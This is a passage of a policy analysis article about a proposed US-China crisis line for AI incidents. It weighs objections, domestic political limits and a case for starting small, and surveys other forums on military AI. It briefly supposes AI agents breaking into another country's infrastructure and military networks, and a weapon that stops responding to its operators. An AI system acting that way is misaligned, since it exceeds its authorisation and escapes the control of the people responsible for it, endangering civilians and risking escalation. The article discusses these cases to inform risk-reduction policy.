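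### Objections, and the case for starting small

Al-Sayed, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has a more basic objection. The nuclear centres worked because governments owned the weapons and knew what they were doing with them. Private companies build the most advanced AI, and Washington regulates them lightly. Some of the hacking incidents of 2026 came to light only because the companies reported them, and Washington can't warn Beijing about incidents it doesn't know about. Al-Sayed argues that without rules for companies, copying the nuclear centres would be pointless and would draw attention away from the developers responsible for the failures.

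That seems right about a commercial model that breaks into a Chinese power company's network, but it is much less of a problem for military systems. When a navy's boat opens fire, the navy has the boat, the logs and the officer who was watching the screen. It may need its contractor to explain the software, but it can require that in the contract. So the nuclear centres are a better model for the military incidents that the channel may leave out than for the commercial ones it seems designed to cover.

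In one of Al-Sayed's scenarios, which falls between the two, a company's AI agents break into another country's infrastructure and from there into military networks, some of which also carry nuclear orders. Al-Sayed notes that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review leaves room for a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects. A quick message saying that no government had ordered the intrusion would then be extremely valuable, but the government sending it would have only just learned of the intrusion.

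Lonergan focuses more on how much to expect from the arrangement than on who holds the information. The arrangement has no enforcement or verification, and it would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance between them. Lonergan therefore judges it as a confidence-building measure, not as arms control. China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation, but Lonergan adds that Beijing also sees AI's security risks as threats to the regime and the party. A Chinese official might therefore consider a chatbot that spreads forbidden political views a serious incident, while an American official would not.

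American politics also limits what the two countries can agree. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed the dialogue but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance". An administration that takes this view will probably accept a voluntary line more readily than a duty to report, let alone the penalties for non-reporting that Yuyuan Tantian has in mind.

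With so little behind it, the channel probably has to start small. The nuclear centres did too, under an agreement that required them to pass on only the missile-launch notices that earlier agreements already called for. The 1987 missile treaty added arms control notices within months of the centres' opening in 1988, and cyber incidents were added 25 years later. Washington and Beijing could begin by each naming an office and exchanging a daily test message. They could then choose one kind of event that both would clearly want to hear about, such as a weapon that no longer responds to its operators and is heading towards the other side's forces. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy similarly call, in their title, for a habit of talking before the first AI crisis.

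The danger is that the two sides never use the line for more than test messages, since such a line takes little effort to maintain and lets both presidents announce a success. It could even do some harm if officials came to believe that it covered military accidents when they had only arranged to discuss chatbots. Still, a staffed line with a narrow purpose can be expanded later, and without one, a duty officer who needs to report an incident has nobody to contact on the other side.

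### Other forums and other rivals

Wider forums have produced less. In February 2026, at the third international summit on responsible military AI, in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a set of 20 principles. These included human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and sharing information about national oversight where security allowed. The United States and China both declined, although both had endorsed a weaker text at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. Russia, which the organisers did not invite in 2023, and North Korea cast the only votes against a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI in December 2024. Russia is not part of the September agreement either. Unlike China, it has working arrangements with the United States, including the risk reduction centres, a hotline and the 1972 agreement, and its pilots and drones meet American and European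 forces often enough to need them. But the New START treaty, which had given the centres much of their daily practice, expired on 5 February 2026.
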